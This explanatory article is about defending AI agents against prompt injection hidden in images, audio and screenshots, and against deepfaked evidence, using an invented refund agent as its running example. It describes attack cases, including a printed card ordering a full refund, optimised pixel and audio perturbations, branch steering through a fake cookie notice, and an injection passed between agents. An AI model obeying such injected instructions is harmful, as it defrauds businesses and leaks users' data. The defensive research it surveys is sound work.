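# Defending AI agents against prompt injection and deepfakes in images, audio and video

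## How media reach an AI agent and how they can mislead it

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions for a user, such as clicking, paying or sending mail. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop in which the agent observes, reasons and acts, often with a memory and tools (other programs it can call). Agents now observe screenshots, photographs, phone calls and video as well as text, and much of this material comes from strangers.

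Such media can mislead an agent by carrying instructions. Prompt injection means placing instructions in content an AI model processes to make the model do something its user did not ask for. Security researchers call it indirect when the instructions come from a third party, and visual when the agent sees them, such as in a picture, a pop-up or a screenshot. Media can also mislead by being fake. Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or altered with generative AI, whether or not the maker intends to deceive. A deepfake is synthetic media presented as a genuine record of a person, object, document or event.

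### A refund agent and a broken lamp

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and attaches a photograph and a thirty-second voice message. The agent can look up the order, read the shop's refund policy, send mail and issue refunds.

The shop is invented, but people already try this fraud on real ones. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* (2026) describes how Scott Tannen, the chief executive of a bedding company, noticed that the rip in a customer's photos of torn sheets did not look like frayed cotton. One of the images still had an AI watermark. 肖 (2026), in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes a man who used AI to fake pictures of rotten durian and other expensive fruit, collected refunds on more than 100 orders worth over 16,000 yuan, and resold the fruit. A court in Hunan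 convicted him of fraud. The OECD incident record *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026) also names Amazon and the French retailer Fnac as targets, though its summary is AI-written. All of these cases were caught, and some were crude, so they show that the fraud exists but not how common it is.

### From pixels and sound to tokens

A language model works on tokens, small units of input that for text are words or pieces of words. Pictures and sound have to take the same form. Anthropic's *Vision*, the company's guide to sending images to its Claude models, gives the arithmetic: Claude processes an image in blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, and each block is one visual token. An image of width $w$ and height $h$ costs

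$$\lceil w/28 \rceil \times \lceil h/28 \rceil$$

tokens, so a lamp photo of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 of them. If a picture exceeds the model's limits, the service normally shrinks it first. A photo of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels goes down to 2,576 by 1,449 on recent Claude models and to 1,456 by 819 on older ones. A filter that runs on the full-size upload therefore gets different pixels from the ones the model gets. Google counts differently for its Gemini models. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a small image costs 258 tokens, audio 32 tokens a second and video 263 a second, which puts the customer's voice message at 960.

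Inside the model each token is a long list of numbers, called an embedding. For text, the model looks the embedding up in a table. For a picture or a sound, a separate neural network called an encoder computes the numbers, and a further step projects them into the space where the text embeddings live. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, write the operation in one line, here with simpler symbols:

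$$\text{output} = D\big(E_{\text{text}}(x_{\text{text}}) \,\|\, E_{\text{image}}(x_{\text{image}})\big)$$

$E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{image}}$ produce the embeddings, the double bar means "joined end to end", and $D$ is the rest of the language model. In LLaVA, one of the two open-source models studied, the projection is a single matrix. Models that take video with sound extend this scheme. *OmniDrop* (2026) describes how these models cut a recording into short chunks and place each chunk's video and audio tokens together, so that a spoken word is next to the frames shown as it was said.

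Screenshots also pass through the image encoder. A computer-use agent receives only screenshots and acts by screen coordinates, so all its information about a web page, including the advertisements, comes through the encoder. A browser-use agent receives screenshots and a list of the page's interactive elements.

Anthropic states that Claude does not receive an image's metadata, which can include the time stamp, the camera model and a signed record of the file's history. Anyone who wants to use that information has to read it from the file before sending the image to the model.

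### Speech as a transcript or as sound

Developers of voice agents can choose between two designs, a choice that developers of image-reading agents mostly lack. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes both. In a chained pipeline, one model transcribes the speech, a text agent decides what to do, and another model speaks the reply. In a speech-to-speech system, a single model handles live audio in both directions, which makes conversation faster and more natural. OpenAI recommends the chained design for workflows with many approvals, because the developer can store the transcript and run policy checks on it before the agent responds.

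*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts direct audio models by how they take in sound. Some convert it into discrete audio tokens from an extended vocabulary, others project continuous acoustic features straight into the text space, and a hybrid group does both. None of them first transcribes the sound into text that a person or a text filter could read.

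A transcript loses information too, including prosody, emotion and emphasis, according to *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026). The paper hypothesizes that when this loss is harmless to the task, a direct model and a chained one built on the same language model should give the same answers and make the same mistakes. The loss is harmless when $I(A;Y \mid T) \approx 0$, where $A$ is the audio, $T$ the transcript and $Y$ the right answer, which means the audio adds almost no information about the answer beyond what is in the transcript.

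The condition divides the refund agent's task in two. A transcript can show whether the customer wants a refund, but not whether the voice belongs to the account holder, so a pipeline that keeps only the transcript discards the evidence a cloned-voice detector would need. A spoken instruction survives transcription and reaches the agent as text. Transcribing first therefore gives the defender something to inspect but does not make the content safe. The transcriber is also a target, since speech recognition was among the main targets of earlier work on doctored audio, as Chen and colleagues note.

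### Why instructions and data share one stream

The shop's policy, the customer's message, the photo and the voice recording end up in one sequence of embeddings. Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries solved this by fixing the command in advance, so that the database can never interpret the form field as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such fix can be applied to language models. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, without treating instructions differently from data.

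Developers put markers around each part of the stream to show whether it comes from the system's owner, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give each part a different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well these markers work. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which marker surrounded the text. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Text written in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with every marker removed, and 85% with markers that attributed the whole conversation to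 the user, so the score depended on style and hardly at all on the markers. The experiment used only text, but it is a reasonable guess that the result extends to words in a photograph, since they enter the same stream.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible when instructions and data share one embedding space and nothing enforces a separation between them. Because the theorem depends on both conditions, it does not rule out enforcing the separation from outside the model. It also does not limit how rare successful attacks can become.

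Voice makes the confusion worse because audio is sometimes supposed to carry instructions. The refund agent should not take instructions from a photograph, but the voice message contains a request that the agent should act on if the policy allows. A developer therefore cannot simply tell the model never to obey audio.

The term prompt injection dates from 2022. At first, people mostly pictured a user typing malicious instructions into a chatbot. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker could be someone other than the user. Once a model fetches web pages or reads mail, anyone who can write to those sources can give it instructions. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, using web page text that was invisible to the human reader, and compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They also built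 an example with the instruction hidden in an image.

In July 2023 Bagdasaryan and colleagues extended the idea to images and sounds in general, using LLaVA and a second open-source model, PandaGPT. They first tried writing the instruction on the picture or adding a voice to the recording, but neither had any effect on those models. They succeeded by using optimisation to adjust pixels or sound samples until the model's first reply contained the attacker's sentence, which then stayed in the conversation history and steered later replies. The method needed full access to the model's weights, and they set no limit on how visible the changes could be. They called the results proofs of concept and reported no success rates. They also identified a delivery route that still matters, in which a user innocently uploads a picture from somewhere else.

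Newer models can read text in pictures and understand speech, so crude attacks using plainly written or spoken instructions now work some of the time. *Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used three such attacks: black-on-white text pasted beside an image, a clip of white-on-black text in a video, and a synthetic voice inserted into a recording. Undefended models followed some of the instructions of each kind.

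### Changing the task and changing the facts

In the injection version of the lamp example, the customer puts a card beside the lamp before photographing it. The card is printed with a message that the claim is already approved and that any software reading the picture should refund the entire order. If the attack works, the agent stops assessing the claim and follows the customer's instruction instead. The photograph can be entirely genuine, so even a perfect deepfake detector would pass it.

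In the forgery version, the lamp is fine, and the customer has an image generator add a crack to the base but no words. The agent checks the photo against the policy, finds damage and pays, as the shop wants it to. Its goal is the same, but it is relying on false evidence about the lamp. A filter that removed every instruction from the photo would not remove the crack, so progress against injection does not automatically count as progress against deepfakes, or the reverse.

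The same separation is harder to keep for identity. Suppose the voice message imitates the shop's manager and tells the agent to waive the refund limit. The message is then both an instruction and a forgery. If the manager never gives orders by voice message, the agent can ignore it as an injection without checking whether the voice is real. If the manager sometimes does, the agent would be right to obey the real manager, so it has to determine whose voice it is. Hatami and colleagues describe the same danger in power grids and factories, where a cloned voice could impersonate an authorised operator.

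### Where a defence can stand

Injection filters, deepfake detectors and provenance checks can process a file before the model receives it. Provenance is verifiable information about where a file came from and how it was edited, and it has to be checked very early. Wang Jialin, a lawyer whom 肖 interviewed, says that shopping platforms often compress uploaded pictures, which may destroy the original file information. There may also be little time for a check. Hatami and colleagues give the example of a power-grid protection relay that runs on a four-millisecond cycle and cannot wait for an audio check that needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal.

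Developers can also defend against prompt injection in the model itself, by training it to rank its user's instructions above anything in the data, or they can mark the data more clearly. To resist forgery, the model would have to recognize that a picture may be false. Anthropic says Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated and advises against relying on it to detect fakes.

Defences at the action restrict what the agent can do after reading the media, which they leave unchanged. They include spending caps, human approval and a guard model, a separate model that inspects inputs, outputs or proposed actions and can stop the agent. David C favours fixed rules that do not depend on a language model, and cites a principle from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop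 to that party's. This works fairly well against the printed card, since no customer may approve their own full refund. It does much less against the painted crack, because the agent is meant to pay for broken lamps. A cap limits the loss per claim, but the durian fraud averaged about 160 yuan an order and would have stayed under most caps. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor whom 肖 also quotes, would send frequent refunders, new accounts and large orders to a human reviewer.

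Finally, the shop can look beyond the submitted media by asking for the lamp back or checking the courier's records. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's advice to insurers, suggests site visits and live video in which the insurer's adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera. Someone could still forge live video, but the forger no longer chooses the shot. Outside checks can also catch a lie told with a genuine photograph, such as a picture of a different broken lamp. They take time and annoy honest people, and Debevoise warns insurers against delaying or wrongly refusing legitimate claims.

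### How to measure a defence

For injection the headline figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It means little without the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

so a rate of 1% per attempt grows to about 63% over a hundred attempts. The definition of success matters too, and a test by Hong and colleagues shows how much. They gave a small undefended model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, recordings with a spoken instruction inserted, one attempt per recording. The model fully carried out 8.5% of the instructions, but the figure rises to 18.4% if partial compliance counts.

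That test also shows why researchers report utility under attack, which is how often the model still completes the user's task when the input contains an attack. The same model answered 60.6% of the users' questions correctly on clean recordings and 25.9% on attacked ones. Most of the harm was in replies that neither obeyed the attacker nor helped the user, which the attack success rate does not count. A defence can cause the same kind of harm by making the model ignore the whole recording.

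The false alarm rate is the share of harmless or genuine inputs that a defence flags. For deepfake detectors it feeds into balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on genuine items and the accuracy on fake ones:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{genuine items passed}}{\text{all genuine items}}+\frac{\text{fake items caught}}{\text{all fake items}}\right)$$

Say the shop receives 1,000 photos and 20 are forged. Software that accepts every photo is right 98% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. A detector that catches 18 of the 20 forgeries and has a false alarm rate of 10% reaches a balanced accuracy of 90%, but 98 of the 116 photos it flags come from honest customers.

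Most detectors output a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a file counts as fake. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. But a shop has to use one threshold. If all files score higher because customers have bought new phones, the AUC can stay high while the false alarm rate at that threshold climbs.

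All of these numbers depend on the kind of attack. A fixed attack is prepared without regard to the defence being tested. Hong and colleagues used fixed attacks, building each injection once and running every defence against the same set. An adaptive attack is one the attacker revises using knowledge of the defence or feedback from it. A fixed set makes it easy to compare defences fairly, but it is a poor guide to how well they will stop an attacker who wants the money. A customer whose first card fails can print another, and David C observes that there are infinitely many ways to reword the phrases a filter blocks.

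## What system design can guarantee against injected instructions

Some designers assume that a clever enough photo will fool any model that reads it. Rather than trying to filter out every rewording of an injected instruction, they build the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little. This protection holds whatever text the photo contains, provided that the software works correctly and someone has correctly marked which inputs to trust.

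### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an early design of this kind, which uses two large language models (LLMs). The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can use tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else a stranger could have written, and has no tools. A controller made of ordinary software passes material between them.

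Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores the text as `VAR1`. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize `VAR1`. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `VAR2` and displays it to the user. The privileged model receives only the variable names. If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, that instruction can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the model that can delete the mailbox.

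Willison's one exception is that the controller may pass an answer to the privileged model if it can check that the answer belongs to a fixed list, such as a set of categories. The protection fails if even one programming mistake lets untrusted text reach that model, or if a user pastes in an attacker's text. Willison called his proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

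*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, including the dual-model design, meant to ensure that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any consequential action. In the strictest, the model only picks from a fixed menu of actions and never reads the results. In another, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything. A third gives each document to its own isolated model, which can pass on only harmless output such as a yes or a no. A fourth deletes the user's prompt before the agent composes its reply, which helps when the user is the attacker. The last turns the plan into a computer program.

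All six patterns give up some generality, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. Even fixing the agent's plan in advance doesn't block every attack. In their example, a user wants today's schedule sent to the boss, so the agent plans to read the calendar and write one email to the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry can still rewrite the whole email, although it cannot add a recipient.

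### CaMeL and labels on data

Debenedetti and colleagues built the program version, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The planning model writes a Python program using only the user's request and the tool descriptions. An interpreter then runs the program, calls the tools and sends untrusted text to a quarantined model wherever the program requires it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call the resulting property control-flow integrity, meaning that the choice and order of tool calls stay within a plan based only on trusted information. Untrusted data can select one of the plan's existing branches but cannot add a new one.

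That protects the plan but not the values in it. If the program mails a document to an address that the quarantined model found in an email, an injection can change the address without changing the program. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its origin and permitted uses. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function. It might forbid sending private data to anyone without the right to read it. Someone has to write these policies, and the guarantee covers only what the policies specify.

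The tags belong to an older field of computer security called information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it in FIDES, a Microsoft system. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a list of people who may read it. When the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the labels combine cautiously:

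$$\ell_z=\ell_x\sqcup\ell_y,\qquad T\sqcup U=U,\qquad \{A,B,C\}\sqcup\{B,C,D\}=\{B,C\}.$$

A result that draws on any untrusted data is labeled untrusted, and only people allowed to read all of its sources may read it. Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. A consequential call goes ahead only if the decision to make it and its inputs are trusted, and a message goes out only if every recipient may read its contents.

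Applied naively, this would stop the agent from acting once it read a stranger's email, because every later decision would be untrusted. FIDES avoids that by hiding untrusted results in variables, as Willison's controller does. Its planner works step by step, whereas CaMeL's writes the whole program at the start. The planner can read a variable's contents, but its later decisions then become untrusted. It can also ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the type of answer. A yes or no carries at most one bit, so a policy may let it influence an action while refusing free text.

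Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted injections. FIDES stopped every attack when its policies were on, but practical attacks got through when they were off. This suggests that hiding text from the planner is not enough when the values themselves can do damage. The secrecy guarantee covers only the direct copying of secrets, so someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may still infer something from the sequence.

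Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap, between agents. They told a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator both ran CaMeL, and neither planner read the planted text. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to the outsider. The fix is to send data through a separate channel and have an interpreter refuse any request that contains tool output.

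They then ran 949 injected tasks once on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with the repair. The attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so for the strongest models the design itself is a stronger reason to expect protection than the benchmark results are.

### The refund agent, rebuilt

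Most of these designs treat the user as trusted. In the lamp shop the person typing may be the attacker, so the trusted instruction has to be the shop's refund policy, and everything the customer sends is untrusted. Suppose the planner turns the policy into this program before any claim arrives:

```
order   = find_order(logged_in_account, item="lamp")
damaged = ask_reader(photo, "Is the lamp damaged?", yes_or_no)

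if damaged and order.age_in_days <= 30:
    refund(order.lamp_price, to=order.original_card)
else:
    send_to_staff(order)
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model. The customer's printed card may fool that model completely, but the model can still return only yes or no. The amount and the destination come from the shop's own records, so the card cannot raise the amount to the price of the whole order, redirect the money or affect someone else's account. The manager's cloned voice also fails, because the program has no branch for waiving a limit.

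The card can still produce a false yes, and the shop then pays for one lamp, just as it would with the painted crack. The design helps the shop by limiting the injection to what a forgery could do, but it doesn't prevent that loss. More generally, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) note in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that a single bit can be enough to steer a planner into the branch an attacker wants. A refund decision depends almost entirely on that one bit.

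A carelessly written program would give an attacker more control if it let the reader set the refund amount, because a check that the answer is a number would accept 500 as well as 40. An overly strict policy would block every refund that depends on a photo, because the photo is untrusted. The shop has to decide how much one untrusted bit can affect.

### Sources, sinks and links

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the example of human customer service. Customers will sometimes lie to an employee who can issue refunds, so the employer limits how much any one customer can get. In OpenAI's analysis, an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. Blocking the sink works even if nobody recognises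 the attack at the source. OpenAI is pessimistic about recognising attacks. One email from 2025, disguised as routine office business about a restructuring, worked in half of the test runs, and filters that classify incoming text usually miss attacks like it.

An agent can leak data by loading a link, because a web address can carry data. If an injection gets the agent to load an address with a customer's details at the end, whoever runs that server receives the details, even if the agent is only loading an image. Restricting the agent to reputable sites doesn't solve this, since a reputable site may redirect it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter check. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records addresses on the public web, and the agent may load an address automatically only if that exact address is in the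 record. For any other address, the agent tries a different site or the user gets a warning.

The reasoning is sound for a single address, since a crawler that knew nothing about the customer is very unlikely to have recorded an address built from the customer's private data. In principle, an agent could still leak a little through its choice among several public addresses. OpenAI also states that the check does not make a page's content trustworthy. For the lamp shop, the check would keep instructions in a photo from sending out customer data through a link, but it would not protect refunds, which are a sink the shop wants the agent to use.

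### Demanding evidence before an action

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes evidence-carrying agents, a design that guards against false beliefs about a picture as well as injected instructions. The model proposes an action, and a schema for that type of action lists the facts that must hold. For a click, the named button must exist at the given coordinates, fit the task and come from a safe source. Separate verifiers examine the raw input using text recognition, the page's code and its accessibility tree (the outline that software exposes for screen readers). They issue certificates recording what they found, where, and how far to trust it. A fixed program then allows the action, asks the user or blocks it, without counting the model's own description as evidence.

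Zhang and colleagues bound the chance that an unsupported claim gets an action approved:

$$\Pr[\text{wrongly allowed}]\le \delta_{\text{schema}}+\delta_{\text{impl}}+\sum_{p}\epsilon_p .$$

The first term is the chance that the schema omits a necessary fact, the second is the chance that a bug bypasses the gate, and each $\epsilon_p$ is the chance that a verifier certifies an unsupported fact $p$. The formula doesn't make these terms small, but developers can use it to identify what to measure.

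Attacks on the verifiers got past the gate in 15% of 1,500 trials. After four fixes, no attack got past it in 1,700 trials. The second result is weak evidence about new attacks because the team aimed the fixes at attacks it had already found, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim robustness against a fully adaptive attacker. In 200 complete tasks, the gate stopped all 140 unsafe actions and let all 60 harmless tasks finish. A browser trial with 120 tasks also had no unsafe actions, but only 85.7% of the harmless tasks succeeded. When the gate consulted one verifier instead of requiring agreement between verifiers, 40% of the false-belief attacks passed.

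For the refund agent, the printed approval would be certified only as text in an untrusted picture, so it would not authorise anything. The painted crack is harder to defend against, because a verifier can correctly certify that the photo shows a crack even though the lamp is intact. A web page's pixels can be compared with its code, but a photo has no such second source, so the shop has to rely on checks outside the submitted media.

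### When the agent has to look at the screen

Strict separation seems impossible for a computer-use agent, which needs the screenshot to choose its next click. A shop's buttons and a stranger's comments appear in the same screenshot, and a click may open a menu or send money, depending on what is under the cursor.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, have the planner write the whole plan before the system looks at the screen, with branches for whatever might appear. Their plans average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. They report that the defended agent keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved undefended, and it counts a task as solved if any of five attempts worked.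 With one attempt the share is 28.4%. The comparison somewhat understates how much performance the defence preserves, because the undefended agent would probably also fail some of those tasks on a second run.

The attacker can also still influence which planned steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues drew a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan had a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the quarantined model returned the advertisement's coordinates and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Every action was in the plan. The researchers call this branch steering. Cross-checks against the page's code and a second model failed to stop stronger versions of it.

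*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose planner sees the page with the untrusted regions covered. The planner can ask a quarantined model about a covered region, and the model answers with a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. On ten purpose-built websites, the agents completed as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Those sites came with correct labels for what to cover. Nikolić and colleagues also had a language model infer the labels, which agreed closely with human labels on three real sites. But when Seip and colleagues tried the method on 115 captured web pages, it left 37% to 44% of the untrusted free text visible.

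The system built by Seip and colleagues covers the whole screen by default and uncovers only what its rules identify as the operator's own content. On 160 captured screens, it exposed no untrusted free text but hid 62% to 77% of the trusted elements. When the agent needs a value from a covered region, such as the name of a software package in a forum post, the system works out the expected value from trusted sources without reading the covered value, then compares the two with fixed code. An attacker can make the comparison fail but cannot make the system accept a value the attacker chose, provided the trusted sources are accurate.

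They compared this system with their own rerun of Foerster and colleagues' design, using GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner and one attempt per task:

| Agent | Tasks completed without attack (36 OSWorld tasks) | Utility under attack (65 other tasks) | Attack success rate on those 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.3% | 98.5% | 38.5% |
| Seip and colleagues | 38.9% | 81.5% | 0% |
| Foerster and colleagues | 8.3% | 27.7% | 0% |

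The OSWorld sample is small, but the loss is too large to dismiss, and some of it looks unavoidable. Seip and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a laptop that meets some condition, when the only evidence is the seller's description. The agent must trust the seller, ask the user or give up. The refund agent faces the same choice with its photo.

### The price and the approval button

Task completion also falls in text-based work. CaMeL lowered it by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues ran on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Stronger planners seem to be better at planning without seeing the data, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve.

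Strong models also resist more attacks on their own, which weakens the case for a design that loses a third of its tasks. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their harder attacks on Claude Opus 5 with its default safeguards. None succeeded, and the model finished all ten tasks. Two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, both emails from a lookalike address. Resisting ten fixed attacks doesn't guarantee security, but companies will be tempted to choose a model that has never yet been fooled over such a design.

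Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that the usual comparison leaves out human labour. Many real agents ask a person before every consequential action, while a design with guarantees can act without asking whenever its policy shows the action to be safe. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that always asked needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19 at a similar completion rate. With no approvals allowed, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and a new planner that takes the policies into account 59.1%. No people took part, and the calculation assumes that a person would approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one.

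That assumption is optimistic. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible, and OpenAI gives the same reason for keeping its link warnings rare. Kolluri et al. and Seip et al. both support this concern with older research on security prompts. None of them measured how often users of AI agents approve an attack, so the concern is well founded for other software but still a guess for AI agents.

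Kolluri and colleagues would also let users approve data instead of actions. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user approves the email once and the agent carries out all ten items. This saves nine interruptions, but one careless click now authorizes ten actions. Approval in the lamp shop has a more basic problem: an employee who gets only the photo and a button can't see the crack any better than the agent could. The approval request would have to include something the customer did not supply, such as the account's refund history.

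## What signatures, watermarks and physical traces can prove about a file

The rebuilt refund agent still pays out based on one yes-or-no answer about a photo, so the shop needs evidence about the photo itself. Evidence about a file can come from a signed record, a mark that an AI generator hid in the file, or a trace of the surroundings in a recording. All three can help show where a file came from. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) separate that question from whether a file looks fake, which detectors assess by looking for traces of generation.

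### How a credential binds a record to a file

The main standard for signed records is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the record a manifest.

Suppose the customer's phone supports the standard. When she photographs the lamp, the phone's software writes statements, called assertions, that record the camera, the action that produced the file, and a hash of the image data. A hash is a short number computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes it. The software lists the hashes of all the assertions in a document called the claim, signs the claim with a private key, and embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the image file.

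To check the file, a program called a validator tests three things:

$$H(\text{image data})=h_{\text{file}},\qquad H(a_i)=h_i\ \text{for each assertion } a_i,\qquad \text{Verify}(\text{claim},\sigma,k)=\text{true}.$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $h_{\text{file}}$ is the hash stored in one of the assertions, the $h_i$ are the hashes stored in the claim, $\sigma$ is the signature and $k$ is the signer's public key. If someone paints a crack into the photo, the hash of the image data no longer matches $h_{\text{file}}$. If the forger replaces $h_{\text{file}}$, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. Correcting the claim then invalidates the signature, so the forger would have to sign again with another key.

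The validator therefore also checks whose key it is. The key comes with a certificate, which must lead back to an authority on the validator's trust list. A trusted time-stamp can show that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, so the credential stays valid after the certificate expires. The validator also checks whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. It may skip the online part of that check, because the query can reveal to an observer which file someone is examining.

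An editing program that supports the standard adds a new manifest and keeps the old ones, so a history builds up. C2PA advises developers to do this only at significant moments, such as creation or export. The history can have gaps, because a program may change a file without updating the record and a later program may then sign the result (C2PA white paper, 2025). Trust in the file then rests on the latest signer.

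A model such as Claude never sees metadata, so an agent has to rely on the validator's report. Because the report uses codes from a standard list, the planner in the previous section's designs can receive "hash mismatch" without reading anything a stranger wrote. The assertions can contain free text, so the quarantined model should handle them.

### What a valid, broken or missing record means

A valid record shows that the holder of a recognised certificate signed this file and that nobody has changed the protected data since. It does not show that the content is true. The specification rules out such judgments, and Young, Vaughan and colleagues say in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. The customer could photograph a different broken lamp, or a screen displaying the painted crack, and a camera that has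 not been tampered with would sign either picture.

How far a signature can be trusted also depends on the signer's equipment. Young and colleagues trust signing in a well-run data centre most, because the administrators want it to work properly. The owner of a home computer can usually alter any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest, so a false statement can carry a valid signature. Phones are better protected. For cameras that sign offline, Young and colleagues think high confidence requires signing inside secure hardware. Certificates under version 2.3 of the standard can reflect these differences in security, but this helps an agent only if its developer has it check for them.

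If the hash does not match, someone may have changed the file, or the validator may have found the wrong manifest. Shrinking a photo for upload breaks the match just as painting a crack into it does. The agent should then ignore what the manifest states about the file, but a mismatch alone does not prove fraud. Under C2PA, software should not display data from an invalid manifest unless it warns that the data should not be attributed to the signer.

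A signature can also be mathematically sound when the signer is missing from the trust list, and whether the signer appears depends partly on which list the validator uses. IPTC (2025), a standards body for the news media, presented C2PA's plan to freeze its interim list on January 1, 2026 and move to an official one. Certificates on the old list are not renewed, so an agent's developer has to decide how to treat files signed with them.

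A missing manifest is the easiest result to produce, because a screenshot doesn't copy it. Young and colleagues therefore recommend adding an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy of the manifest. They also consider fingerprints, which are approximate hashes that change little when a picture is resized. They found 60 possible combinations of results from checking all three under attack or error, and only 20 gave high confidence. In those 20, either the attached manifest is valid and matches the file, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose exact hash matches the file. Both require an exact copy, so if a shop's website compresses every upload, the agent may still recover the manifest through the watermark, but it can no longer confirm that the picture is the one the phone signed.

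Accurate records can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe a "reversal" attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photo. The tool truthfully records that AI changed the picture, and a careless checker reports the photo as AI-generated. A marketplace seller could use this to discredit an honest photo in a dispute with a buyer. A person would spot the trick if shown where the edit was made alongside a preview of the original. An agent would need the same details, not just an "AI used" flag.

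### Marks hidden in pixels and sound

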